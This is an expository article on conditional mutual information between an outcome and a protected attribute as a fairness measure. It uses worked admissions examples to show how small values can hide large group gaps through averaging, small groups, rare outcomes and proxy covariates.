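# Conditional mutual information between outcome and protected attribute as a fairness measure, and what small values can and cannot mean

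## What the measure is and what it is meant to show

Conditional mutual information is a quantity from information theory that measures how strongly two variables are associated among cases that are alike in a third. Fairness researchers use it to test whether an outcome, Y, is still associated with a protected attribute, A, among people with the same covariates, X. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment, and the covariates are the other recorded facts that the comparison holds fixed. The measure is written I(Y;A|X). It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Y and A are independent given X. Many readers take a value close to zero as a sign of fair treatment.

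University admissions are a convenient example, which *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) also uses. Let Y be the decision to admit or reject, and let A be the applicant's sex, with two values to keep the arithmetic short. Let X be everything else in the application file, including grades, test scores and the department the applicant chose. The question is how files, groups and decisions are related, whether or not an algorithm made the decisions. Y could also be a recorded label such as "repaid the loan" or the output of a model.

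### From entropy to I(Y;A|X)

The starting point is entropy, a measure of how uncertain one is about a quantity before seeing it:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of applicants in group a, and the sum runs over the groups. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one bit is about 0.693 nats. If half the applicants are women, H(A) is log 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for two groups. If a tenth are women, it is 0.325 nats, because guessing "man" is usually right. If there are no women, it is zero.

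Conditional entropy, H(A|Y), is the average uncertainty about A that remains after seeing Y. Mutual information, I(Y;A) = H(A) − H(A|Y), is how much knowing the admissions decision reduces uncertainty about the applicant's sex, on average. It is symmetric, so knowing the applicant's sex reduces uncertainty about the decision by the same amount.

Conditional mutual information is the same subtraction for someone who already has the file. In the compact form that Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, give:

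I(Y;A|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,Y)

Suppose a clerk reads an application with the name and sex blacked out and tries to guess the applicant's sex. H(A|X) is the clerk's remaining uncertainty. The measure subtracts from it the uncertainty left once the clerk also learns whether the university admitted the applicant. If learning the decision never changes the clerk's odds, the value is zero. The value cannot exceed H(A|X), which is low when X contains proxies, facts from which the clerk can already largely work out the sex.

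A second way to write the quantity looks different and gives the same number:

I(Y;A|X) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y,a|x) log [ p(y,a|x) / ( p(y|x) p(a|x) ) ]

The outer sum runs over the covariate values x, and p(x) is the share of applicants who have those values. The inner sum runs over the combinations of decision and group. Among applicants with covariates x, p(y,a|x) is the share who belong to group a and received decision y, p(y|x) is the share who received decision y, and p(a|x) is the share who belong to group a. The product p(y|x)p(a|x) is what the joint share would be if decision and group were independent among these applicants. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual joint distribution and this product, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are the same. The outer sum averages these divergences, weighted by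 p(x).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction in the second form by p(y|x) gives p(a|x,y) / p(a|x). The average logarithm of this ratio is H(A|X) − H(A|X,Y), which is the first form.

So the value is zero when p(y,a|x) = p(y|x) p(a|x) for every x that occurs, which is the definition of conditional independence. In the example, this means that men and women have the same admission rate at every x where both apply.

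### Two departments

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a university with two departments, and X includes only the department. The counts are invented.

| Department | Group | Applied | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Men | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Chemistry | Women | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| English | Men | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| English | Women | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Both | Men | 500 | 260 | 52% |
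| Both | Women | 500 | 140 | 28% |

The groups' overall admission rates differ by 24 percentage points (the parity gap), but the conditional gap, the difference between the groups' rates among people with the same X, is zero in both departments.

Each department has 500 applicants who split 80 to 20 by sex, so H(A|X) is 0.500 nats. Chemistry admitted 240 men and 60 women and rejected 160 men and 40 women, so both groups also split 80 to 20. The same is true in English, except that women are the 80 percent. Knowing the decision therefore doesn't reduce the uncertainty about an applicant's sex, so H(A|X,Y) is also 0.500 nats and I(Y;A|X) is zero. The divergence form gives the same result. Admitted men make up 240/500, or 0.48, of chemistry's applicants, and the share admitted times the share who are men is 0.6 × 0.8, also 0.48. The ratio of the two is 1, so its logarithm is 0, and the same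 holds for every other cell.

Without conditioning on department, the decision does give information about an applicant's sex. Men are 65% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, so I(Y;A) = 0.030 nats.

The reverse case is just as easy to build. Suppose 250 men and 250 women apply to each department. Chemistry admits 60% of the men and 20% of the women, while English admits 20% of the men and 60% of the women. Each sex gets 200 places, a 40% admission rate, so the parity gap and I(Y;A) are both zero, but I(Y;A|X) is 0.086 nats. The divergence for each department cannot be negative, so the bias against women in chemistry and the bias against men in English add up in I(Y;A|X), whereas they cancel in the parity gap.

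Neither zero implies the other, then, and an identity accounts for both cases:

I(Y;A|X) = I(Y;A) − I(Y;X) + I(Y;X|A)

The second term on the right is the information that the department provides about the decision, and the third is the information it provides when the applicant's sex is already known. The sum is 0.030 − 0.086 + 0.056 = 0 in the first university and 0 − 0 + 0.086 = 0.086 in the second. Conditioning on a variable can lower or raise the dependence between decision and sex, and the parity gap does not show which will happen.

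The first table resembles a well-known real case. In autumn 1973, Berkeley's graduate division admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, recount that adjusting for department turned the gap into a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that reject most applicants. They regard the second pattern, where disparities within segments cancel out overall, as rare in practice.

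### Its place among fairness criteria

Ritov and colleagues use the Berkeley case to argue for a general criterion, conditional parity, which requires equal outcome rates across groups among people with the same chosen covariates, or I(Y;A|X) = 0. They give the example of a woman at a consulting firm who complains that men in her position do better. By comparing herself only with men in her position, she implicitly permits the firm to treat other positions differently. Any choice of X likewise permits different treatment of people with different values of X, and the formula can't be used to check whether that is justified.

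With nothing held fixed, conditional parity becomes demographic parity, I(Y;A) = 0. Other familiar criteria come from changing what stands in the two places.

| Criterion | In the place of Y | In the place of X |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | a decision or prediction | nothing |
| Conditional parity | a decision or prediction | the chosen covariates |
| Separation (equalized odds) | a prediction | the true label |
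| Equal opportunity | a prediction | the true label, favourable cases only |
| Sufficiency | the true label | the prediction |

Separation is the most common fairness criterion in the machine-learning literature. For a lender, it means that the model approves the same share of each group among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would default. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, formally states that the conditional mutual information between prediction and protected attribute, given the true label, is zero if and only if separation holds.

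Whether a tool counts as fair can depend on what one conditions on. Hertweck and Räz recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the chance of rearrest. ProPublica compared the tool's scores across races among people with the same rearrest record, found a difference, and called the tool biased. This complaint concerns separation. The tool's maker replied that the scores were equally accurate for black and white defendants, which concerns sufficiency. Both sides were right about their own criterion.

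These criteria are yes-or-no conditions, but Hertweck and Räz made them gradual by saying that a criterion holds "to degree d" when the corresponding information value is at most d. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022) contains a related result. The dependence a model introduces is the mutual information between its prediction and the attribute, minus the mutual information between the true label and the attribute. This difference cannot exceed the separation value. A small separation value therefore limits how much a model adds to the disparity already in its labels, but it does not limit the disparity in the labels themselves.

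### Why researchers chose it

Mutual information is attractive partly because it registers any form of dependence. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *INFOFAIR*, contrast it with the correlation coefficient, which captures only linear association and can be zero even when two variables are clearly related. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, raise a similar concern about comparing average scores, because two groups can have the same average but different spreads, and a wider spread can do harm. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 cases, the groups' scores differed in spread, and the measure for separation was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly zero when the scores were fair.

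Mutual information can also be used to compare many groups at once. A difference or ratio of rates compares only two groups, and K groups form K(K−1)/2 pairs. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues combine sex, race and relationship status, each with two values, into eight groups, which would require 28 pairwise comparisons. Mutual information treats the combination as a single attribute with eight values. Combining attributes matters because checking them one at a time can miss a disparity. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a set of job applicants whose acceptance rates are equal by gender and equal by race, even though two of the four gender-race groups are accepted less often than the other two.

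The measure is also convenient because it is a single number, which an engineer can monitor during training or add to the loss function as a penalty. Xu gives a reason to trust it. Suppose an auditor computes one bounded score from the prediction and another from the protected attribute, each centred to average zero within every true label. The average absolute covariance between the scores within labels, divided by the product of their largest absolute values, is at most √(2·I(Y;A|X)). If the measure is small, no such pair of scores can reveal much conditional dependence on average across labels, but the dependence could still be large within a rare label.

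*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) uses the measure mainly because it is tractable and fits existing training methods, and acknowledges that it has caveats as a measure of fairness. These practical advantages were probably a large part of its appeal elsewhere too.

Conditional mutual information has no fixed scale, so Steinberg and colleagues divide I(Y;A|X) by H(A|X). A result of 0 then means conditional independence, and 1 means that the outcome and covariates together completely reveal the attribute. Hertweck and Räz use the same division but acknowledge that the meaning of intermediate values is an open question. Monnier and colleagues add that raw values for different criteria are not generally comparable.

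### From audit tools to database audits

Fairness research first used mutual information without conditioning. In the early 2010s, Kamishima and colleagues defined a "prejudice index" based on the mutual information between a binary prediction and a binary protected attribute, and developed a training method, Prejudice Remover, that penalises it. The index expresses demographic parity in terms of information, so it is above zero whenever the two groups' rates of positive prediction differ, even if a job qualification would explain the difference.

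*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that searches an application's data for "unwarranted associations". These are statistically significant links between a protected attribute and the application's output, found in some meaningful part of the user population, for which there is no explanatory factor. The developer lists the explanatory attributes, properties on which it is acceptable to differentiate, and the tool measures the association among users who share them. For attributes with several categories, such as race, it uses mutual information. Tramèr and colleagues liken explanatory factors to the American legal notion of business necessity, and say that which ones are acceptable depends on context and policy.

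They tried the tool on a file of 4,425 Berkeley applicants. In the half they held out for testing, the university had admitted 32% of the women and 48% of the men. After conditioning on department, the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.798). One department showed a clear disparity, admitting 51 of 60 women and 269 of 430 men. For this run the tool used differences in admission rates, which can be positive or negative and so can cancel out across departments. With conditional mutual information, that department would have added a small positive amount, about 0.003 nats, to the overall average.

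From 2020, the conditional version became more common in research on training models. *FR-Train* (2020) shows how to train a neural network for equalized odds by putting the conditional mutual information between prediction and attribute, given the true label, into a form the network can optimise. Steinberg and colleagues extended the measure to continuous predictions, such as prices, in a form that doesn't require access to the model's workings. When labels and attributes are discrete, Xu's 2026 method drops the auxiliary networks and penalises the value computed directly from counts. *MIFair* uses mutual information as the common measure in a single template for demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equality of accuracy.

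Audits have moved from models to the data behind them. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, define a fairness criterion for a database as a statement that outcome and protected attribute are independent, with or without "admissible" attributes held fixed. They test, for example, whether earning more than $50,000 is independent of sex among people who work the same hours, using 10,000 rows of the Adult dataset of American incomes. They start from conditional mutual information but replace it with a related distance, because a single person's record can change mutual information too much for the privacy guarantee they want.

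Other statistics have also been used to address the same question. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, tests rankings whose scoring rule is secret. The method removes whatever the task-relevant features account for from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures the remaining association with distance correlation. Ferrara argues for looking at conditional as well as overall dependence because a gap may come from a legitimate feature, and because a system that looks fair on average may still rank members of one group below others with identical features.

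### The usual reading of a small value

Surveys and methods papers mostly treat lower values as fairer. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) lists mutual information between prediction and attribute among its measures, with lower values representing better fairness. Monnier and colleagues write that zero indicates complete fairness "under the chosen notion". The exception is Hertweck and Räz, who write that improving these metrics does not mean achieving fairness, even incrementally.

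A smaller value of the conditional measure is usually taken to mean that X "explains away" more of the link between outcome and group, as Asemota and Hooker put it in the first version of their paper in 2025. In the 2026 revision, Rudoler and colleagues more cautiously describe the value as a summary of conditional association and warn that a process with a value of exactly zero can still show a large parity gap.

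The 2025 wording fits the first university well enough, since the dependence there falls from 0.030 nats to zero when one compares applicants to the same department. But explaining away is a change from I(Y;A) to I(Y;A|X), and I(Y;A|X) alone does not give the size of that change. A university that admitted students by a lottery among all its applicants would also have an I(Y;A|X) of zero, but department would have explained nothing because admission was not linked to the protected attribute in the first place.

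## How large a difference in treatment a small value allows

Measured values are almost never exactly zero, so anyone who reports one has to work out what it means for the people concerned. A value of 0.001 nats, for example, looks negligible but may not be, because the measure grows with the square of the gap between the groups and averages over everyone, including the many people whom a gap may not affect.

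### From nats to percentage points

A stratum is the set of applicants who share the same covariate values x. Within a stratum, p is the share of applicants who are women, q is the overall admission rate, and d is the conditional gap, the women's admission rate minus the men's. The two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the stratum, average to q, so the women's rate is q + (1−p)d and the men's is q − pd.

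Write I(x) for the stratum's own value, the inner sum in the divergence form of the measure. It splits into one divergence per group, each comparing that group's admission rate with the overall rate:

I(x) = p · D(q + (1−p)d ‖ q) + (1−p) · D(q − pd ‖ q)

where D(r‖q) = r log(r/q) + (1−r) log((1−r)/(1−q)). D is zero at r = q, and that is also its minimum, so its slope there is zero too. Close to q the leading term is therefore quadratic, D(r‖q) ≈ (r−q)² / (2q(1−q)). Putting in the two rates gives a numerator of p(1−p)²d² + (1−p)p²d², which simplifies to p(1−p)d²:

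I(x) ≈ p(1−p)d² / (2q(1−q))

The approximation is close even for large gaps. In the university where chemistry favoured men by 40 points and English favoured women by 40 points, it gives 0.083 nats, and the exact value is 0.086.

With equal groups and an admission rate of one half, the formula reduces to d²/2. A gap of 5 percentage points gives 0.05²/2, or 0.00125 nats. A gap of 1 point gives 0.00005 nats, and a gap of 20 points gives 0.02. Because the gap is squared, an engineer who cuts the value by 90% during training has cut the gap by only about two thirds.

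The table uses the exact formula to convert each value back into the gap, in percentage points, that produces it when the university admits half of the applicants.

| Value in the stratum (nats) | Smaller group is 50% | Smaller group is 10% | Smaller group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.0025 | 7 | 12 | 34 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 17 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 23 | out of reach |

The last three values are the thresholds Xu uses to compare training methods at low levels of violation, on a task with 20 occupations and nine racial groups. On that task, none of the thresholds corresponds to a single gap. For a yes-or-no decision about two equal groups, the strictest of the three would allow a 7-point gap.

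### Small groups and rare outcomes

An example explains the right-hand column. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them women, and the university rejects every woman while admitting 5,000 of the 9,900 men. The value is 0.007 nats. With an overall admission rate of 50%, no treatment of the women could raise it to 0.01.

Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, reject the measure for this reason when one group far outnumbers the other. If nearly everyone belongs to the majority, the majority's rate is nearly the overall rate, so its divergence is close to zero. The minority's divergence may be large, but it gets very little weight. They also generated joint distributions at random and plotted the conditional mutual information of each against the distance between the two groups' outcome distributions. Some had small values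 despite large distances. They prefer to measure that distance directly, without weighting by group size. They use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a yes-or-no decision within one stratum, it equals the size of the conditional gap.

Rare outcomes have the same effect, because the measure treats Y and A symmetrically. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women compete for 100 scholarships and men win all of them, the value is again 0.007 nats. Although no woman wins a scholarship, the gap in award rates is now only 2 percentage points, which some readers would call small.

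The simulations in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) combine the two effects. Each run generated 10,000 people with random scores, then reassigned group membership in a chosen fraction of the data so that the favoured group held the top scores. With 90% of people in the protected group and 90% of decisions positive, discrimination could be close to its maximum while mutual information stayed near zero. At the maximum, every rejection falls on the protected group, and mutual information is 0.011 nats. The survey divides mutual information by the geometric mean of the two entropies to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.03.

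This case is less damning than it sounds because the plain difference in acceptance rates, 100% against 89%, is also small, as Žliobaitė acknowledges. It counts as near-total discrimination if one considers that all the rejections fall on one group, but not if one considers each person's chance of being rejected. The survey takes the first view and recommends the "normalized difference", which is the gap divided by the largest gap possible at the given rates. It advises against using mutual information at all, partly because the curve also understates discrimination in the middle of the range, where group sizes do not explain the understatement.

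### What averaging hides

The full measure averages I(x), the value for a single stratum, over all strata, weighting each by its share of people. Very different patterns across strata can produce the same average.

Two hypothetical universities each have 100,000 applicants. In every stratum, half the applicants are women and the overall admission rate is one half. At the first university, men's and women's admission rates differ by 5 percentage points in every stratum, which gives a conditional mutual information of 0.00125 nats. The second treats men and women identically except in strata that together hold 1% of applicants, where it admits 75% of the men and 25% of the women. I(x) is 0.131 nats in those strata and zero elsewhere, so the average is about 0.0013 nats. An auditor who saw only the two averages could not tell which university had the small gap in every stratum and which had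 the large gap in a few.

Compared with admitting men and women at the same 50% rate, the first university turns away 1,250 additional women out of 50,000 (2.5%), and the second turns away 125 out of 500 (25%). Squaring the gaps gives more weight to the large gap concentrated in a small group. A plain average of the gaps would be 5 percentage points at the first university and half a point at the second, so it would make the concentrated gap even harder to detect.

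The overall value can also be small when some strata exclude women completely. In a balanced stratum that admits every man and no woman, I(x) is log 2, or 0.693 nats. An overall value of 0.001 nats therefore allows about one applicant in 700 to be in such strata. Among 100,000 applicants, 72 women could all be rejected while 72 men with the same covariates are all admitted.

Two alternatives avoid the averaging. One is to report the value for each stratum separately, I(Y;A|X=x), which is the I(x) used above. The other is to report the largest of them:

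I_max = max over x of I(Y;A|X=x)

This is 0.00125 nats at the first university and 0.131 at the second. Similar proposals exist for comparisons between protected groups, and they extend easily to strata of X. After talking with legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends using the largest of all the group comparisons as the final score. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021), inspired by John Rawls's theory of distributive justice, computes a fairness metric for every combination of protected attributes and takes the ratio of the lowest result to the highest.

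The maximum, I_max, does not account for how many people a stratum contains, and with a detailed application file most strata contain very few. One man admitted and one woman rejected, alone in their stratum, give log 2, the highest value possible for two groups. An auditor who reports I_max therefore needs a minimum stratum size or a confidence interval. I_max also has the weakness for small groups, since a stratum where women are 1% of applicants will rarely supply the maximum, however the university treats them.

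### What a small value does guarantee

Once the group shares are known, an upper limit on the measure does limit the distance between the groups, although Khodadadian and colleagues conclude that it does not. Their conclusion, taken alone, would make a small value almost uninformative. The limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by the square root of half their Kullback-Leibler divergence.

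For a yes-or-no outcome, Pinsker's inequality says that D(r‖q) is at least 2(r−q)². Applying it to both groups in a stratum gives

I(x) ≥ 2p(1−p)d², and so |d| ≤ √( I(x) / (2p(1−p)) )

This bound holds exactly at any admission rate. With groups of equal size, a stratum value of 0.00125 nats guarantees that admission rates differ by at most 5 percentage points. If women are 1% of the stratum, the same value guarantees only that the rates differ by at most 25 points.

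The group share also explains why a result that Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) proved in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* seems to contradict Khodadadian and colleagues' conclusion. They study representations, which are processed versions of a person's data that decision rules use in place of the original. They show that the mutual information between representation and protected attribute is at least as large as a function of the parity gap of any rule that sees only the representation. The function is convex and strictly increasing in the gap, so limiting the information limits the gap for every such rule. But the function also depends on the share of people in the protected group, which Gupta and colleagues hold fixed and Khodadadian and colleagues let vary. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees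 via Adversarial Inference* (2025) points out that the theorem limits a function of the gap, so one has to invert the function to get a limit in percentage points.

Averaged over strata, the inequality limits the mean of 2p(1−p)d². If the groups are equal in size everywhere, the root-mean-square gap is at most √(2·I(Y;A|X)). For any particular stratum the guarantee is much weaker. If the stratum holds a share w of all applicants, then

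|d| ≤ √( I(Y;A|X) / (2w·p(1−p)) )

If a balanced stratum contains 1% of the applicants and the overall value is 0.0013 nats, the gap can be at most 51 points, so the second university's 50-point gap is close to the maximum. At an overall value of 0.001 nats, the limit exceeds 100 points for a balanced stratum that contains fewer than one in 500 applicants, so it gives them no protection.

Xu's bound on the average covariance between two bounded scores extends the guarantee to outcomes with many values. Within a stratum, the covariance is at most twice the total variation distance between the joint distribution of outcome and attribute and the product of their marginals, multiplied by the largest absolute value of each score. Pinsker's inequality bounds twice that distance by √(2·I(x)). By Jensen's inequality, the average of √(2·I(x)) over strata is at most the square root of the average of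 2·I(x), which gives Xu's bound.

An auditor might use "admitted or not" and "woman or not" as the two scores, each shifted to average zero. With equal groups and a 50% admission rate, the scaled covariance in a stratum is exactly |d|, so the theorem limits the average gap to √(2·I(Y;A|X)), or 5 percentage points at 0.00125 nats. As stated, the theorem requires a score that averages zero in every stratum, and no useful score computed from the decision alone meets that condition if admission rates differ between strata. But the proof treats each stratum separately, so the bound still holds if the auditor recentres the score in each one.

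The word "bounded" also matters, because the theorem divides by the largest values, whereas correlation divides by standard deviations, which are small for rare events. In Xu's example, the outcome is a copy of the attribute, and one of its two values is very rare. If the rare value occurs once in a thousand cases, the mutual information is 0.008 nats and the bound is 0.13, yet the correlation between outcome and attribute is 1. Small mutual information therefore does not rule out a strong correlation, even before averaging over strata.

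### No sign and no natural scale

Because d is squared, the measure does not show which group is favored. If a university swapped the admission rates of men and women in every balanced stratum, the value would not change. Žliobaitė gives this as one reason not to use mutual information to quantify discrimination. Publishing the signed conditional gaps next to the value is an easy remedy.

Vologdin and colleagues, in work on auditing databases under privacy protection, object that mutual information has no upper limit, which makes it hard to tell low dependence from high. This is slightly overstated for the common case of two groups, where the value cannot exceed 0.693 nats. Even so, a 5-point gap between equally sized groups produces a value only 0.2% of that maximum. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (2020) divides by H(A|X), which puts the measure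 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the result still grows with roughly the square of the gap when the gap is small.

Vologdin and colleagues propose three substitutes. The closest to the original is twice the squared total variation distance between the actual joint distribution and the one that independence would give. They state its range as 0 to 2, but with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome it equals 8p²(1−p)²d² and never exceeds 0.5. For equal groups this is d²/2 again, so the values are as small as before. In the Adult data, about 30.4% of men and 11.0% of women earn more than $50,000, and this gap of 19 points gives a value of 0.015.

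With covariates held fixed, the substitute can give unequal treatment a lower score than the measure it replaces would. The published algorithm averages the distances over strata and squares the result. Of the two universities above, the one with a 5-point gap everywhere scores 0.00125, and the one with a 50-point gap for one applicant in a hundred scores 0.0000125. The paper's privacy proof squares the distances before averaging them, which would give both universities 0.00125. Users of the score therefore need to know which version their software computes.

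Another substitute counts the rows that one would have to add or delete to make outcome and attribute independent, which gives it an obvious unit. For sex and income in the Adult data the estimate is about 4,570 rows. In a synthetic dataset the count rose almost in proportion to the parity gap, rather than to its square. The exact count takes too much computation, so the paper uses an approximation from a logic solver that works on blocks of 100 rows, which is still 100 to 1,000 times slower than the paper's other two algorithms. The remaining substitute adds up the contributions of the k records that depart furthest from independence. It shows whether a few records account for most of the violation, but the user has to choose k, and the paper gives no principled rule for doing so. None of the three substitutes has a sign to show which group is favoured.

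For finer judgements, Vologdin and colleagues suggest comparing a score with that of a baseline criterion that the data probably satisfy. In the Adult data, they take the scores of 0.015 for sex and income and 0.002 for race and income as a sign of stronger bias by sex. The largest racial gap is 14 points, between 11.8% of American Indians and 26.1% of Asian Americans. The squares of the sex and race gaps differ by a factor of less than two, but the scores differ by a factor of more than seven. Most of the remaining difference comes from group sizes, because a large majority of people in the data are white. Even a comparison within one dataset can therefore rank a disparity low because few people belong to the affected groups.

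## How proxies among the covariates push the value towards zero

Two groups can be equal in size overall but very unequal within strata when X contains proxies for the protected attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Researchers usually worry about proxies because, as Ferrara explains, deleting sex or race from the data does not produce equal treatment if other features encode the same information. Proxies cause a different problem when an auditor holds them fixed, because the better X identifies the group, the fewer people share covariates with someone from the other group. I(Y;A|X) then shrinks towards zero even if every decision stays the same.

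### The upper limit

The proof takes one line. Entropy is never negative, so subtracting it can only make a quantity smaller:

I(Y;A|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,Y) ≤ H(A|X)

The two sides are equal when the outcome and the covariates together determine the attribute. In the example of guessing an applicant's sex, the decision can remove only the uncertainty that remains after the clerk has read the file.

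If X determines A, then H(A|X) is zero and so is the measure. The divergence form gives the same result in each stratum. Where all applicants are men, p(a|x) is 1 for men and p(y,a|x) equals p(y|x), so every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply to a university, that all the men went to boys' schools and all the women to girls' schools, and that the university admits every man and rejects every woman. Without covariates, the value is 0.693 nats, the highest possible for two groups. With the type of school in X, it is zero, because no man and woman have the same X.

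### A proxy that is right 99% of the time

Perfect proxies are rare, but a good one has nearly the same effect. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and the university admits 70% of the men and 50% of the women. Some boys' schools take a few girls and some girls' schools take a few boys, so the type of school matches the applicant's sex for 99% of applicants. The university ignores the type of school, so a woman from a boys' school has the same 50% chance as any other woman.

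| School type | Group | Applied | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys' | Men | 4,950 | 3,465 | 70% |
| Boys' | Women | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Girls' | Men | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Girls' | Women | 4,950 | 2,475 | 50% |

The mutual information between outcome and protected attribute is 0.021 nats when nothing is held fixed. It falls to 0.0008 nats, 25 times smaller, when X includes school type, although the gap between the groups is 20 points in both types of school.

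For the boys' schools, the overall admission rate is 69.8%, so the men's rate of 70% contributes almost nothing. The women's rate of 50% differs much more, with a divergence of 0.085 nats, but women are only 1% of the stratum, which shrinks their contribution to 0.00085 nats. The girls' schools give nearly the same result with the sexes swapped.

In the identity I(Y;A|X) = I(Y;A) − I(Y;X) + I(Y;X|A), the last term is zero because school type makes no difference to admission among applicants of the same sex. I(Y;X) is 0.0202 nats, since 69.8% of applicants from boys' schools get in and only 50.2% of those from girls' schools. Subtracting it removes 96% of I(Y;A), so an auditor might wrongly conclude that school type explains 96% of the link between sex and admission, even though the admissions office never looked at school type. Adding any covariate that has no bearing on the decision once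 the applicant's sex is known can lower the value but never raise it, because I(Y;X|A) is then zero and I(Y;X) cannot be negative.

The next table varies how often school type matches sex, while the overall admission rates stay at 70% and 50%. The second column counts the applicants, out of 10,000, who belong to the smaller group in their stratum. The last column is √(2·I(Y;A|X)), the limit on the typical gap when the groups are equal in size in every stratum.

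| School type matches sex | In the smaller group of their stratum | H(A\|X), nats | I(Y;A\|X), nats | Gap suggested if strata were balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 5,000 | 0.693 | 0.021 | 20 points |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.325 | 0.0076 | 12 points |
| 99% | 100 | 0.056 | 0.0008 | 4 points |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00008 | 1 point |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

The second column measures overlap, the presence of both groups among people with the same X. At 99%, all the evidence in the data about unequal treatment of similar applicants depends on 50 women from boys' schools and 50 men from girls' schools. At 99.9%, it depends on five of each. The conditional mutual information falls almost exactly in proportion to these counts.

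A reader who knows the group shares within each stratum can avoid the mistake in the last column. With p = 0.01, the limit |d| ≤ √( I(x) / (2p(1−p)) ) is 21 points for the boys' schools and 20 for the girls', so the true gap falls within it. The limit can't be calculated from the value alone, so readers of published audits that give only the value have to guess p.

### One strong proxy or many weak ones

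School type is a covariate that reveals sex by itself. Many weak covariates can do the same together. Sharma takes this distinction from Hilde Weerts and colleagues, who call the first case a simple proxy and the second a complex proxy.

Suppose the application form records 25 yes-or-no facts, such as hobbies and school subjects, and each matches the applicant's sex 70% of the time, independently of the others within each sex. Conditioning on one of them lowers the conditional mutual information only from 0.021 to 0.018 nats. Conditioning on all 25 lowers it to about 0.0012 nats, because together they leave only 0.049 nats of uncertainty about the applicant's sex, less than is left by the school type that matches sex 99% of the time. Real facts about people overlap, so the same drop would take more than 25 of them, but a detailed application file has more than 25.

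These values assume an unlimited population. Among 10,000 applicants, hardly any two would give the same 25 answers. An auditor who estimated the value from counts in each stratum would find nearly everyone alone in theirs, and a stratum of one person contributes zero to the estimate.

Covariates can also reveal the group together when none of them reveals anything alone. Suppose all applicants attended boarding schools, each with a North House and a South House. At half the schools the boys live in North House and the girls in South House, and at the other half the arrangement is reversed. If each school sends equal numbers of boys and girls, neither the school's name nor the house's name alone helps predict an applicant's sex, but together they determine it. A search for proxies that examines one covariate at a time would miss this.

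Examining what each covariate adds to the others has the opposite weakness. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, a paper on what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, define "proxy fairness" as the condition that

I(X_j; A | X_−j) = 0

where X_j is one covariate and X_−j is all the rest. This detects information about the group that only X_j supplies. If the file records both the school type and the sports league the school plays in, and each determines the other, then each adds nothing to the other and both satisfy the condition, however well they reveal sex.

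Computing H(A|X) for the complete set of covariates reveals both patterns. Steinberg and colleagues estimate such entropies by training a classifier to predict the group from the variables held fixed, then averaging −log of the probability it gave to each person's true group. If the classifier misses a pattern like the boarding houses, the estimate will be too high. A low estimate on fresh data is therefore good evidence of a proxy, but a high one may only mean that the classifier was too simple.

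### One revealing value

Mutual information is an average over everyone, so it can also be small when a covariate reveals the group of only a few people. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 women list membership of a women's rowing club, and no man does. Membership identifies the sex of those 100 applicants but is almost uninformative about the other 9,900, so its mutual information with sex is 0.007 nats, about 1% of the maximum. If the university rejects all the members and admits half the men and half the other women, I(Y;A|X) with club membership in X is zero, because the members' stratum contains no men and admission rates are equal among non-members.

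Sharma proposes a test for such cases. The distributional proxy test finds the value, or range of values, at which a group makes up the largest share of people, and compares that share with a threshold. If π is the group's share of the whole population, the threshold is

T(B,π) = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

B is a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Here it is the probability that a group member has the value in question, divided by the probability that a non-member has it. Multiplying the prior odds of membership, π/(1−π), by B gives the odds after seeing the value, and T is those odds expressed as a share.

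Fixing B requires equally strong evidence for every group. A flat rule that flags any value at which a group makes up 95% of people requires a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that is half the population, 614 for one that is 3%, and only 4.75 for one that is 80%. A flat rule therefore overlooks most proxies for small minorities. With B fixed at 19, the level Sharma uses for illustration, the threshold is 95% for a group that is half the population and 83% for one that is a fifth.

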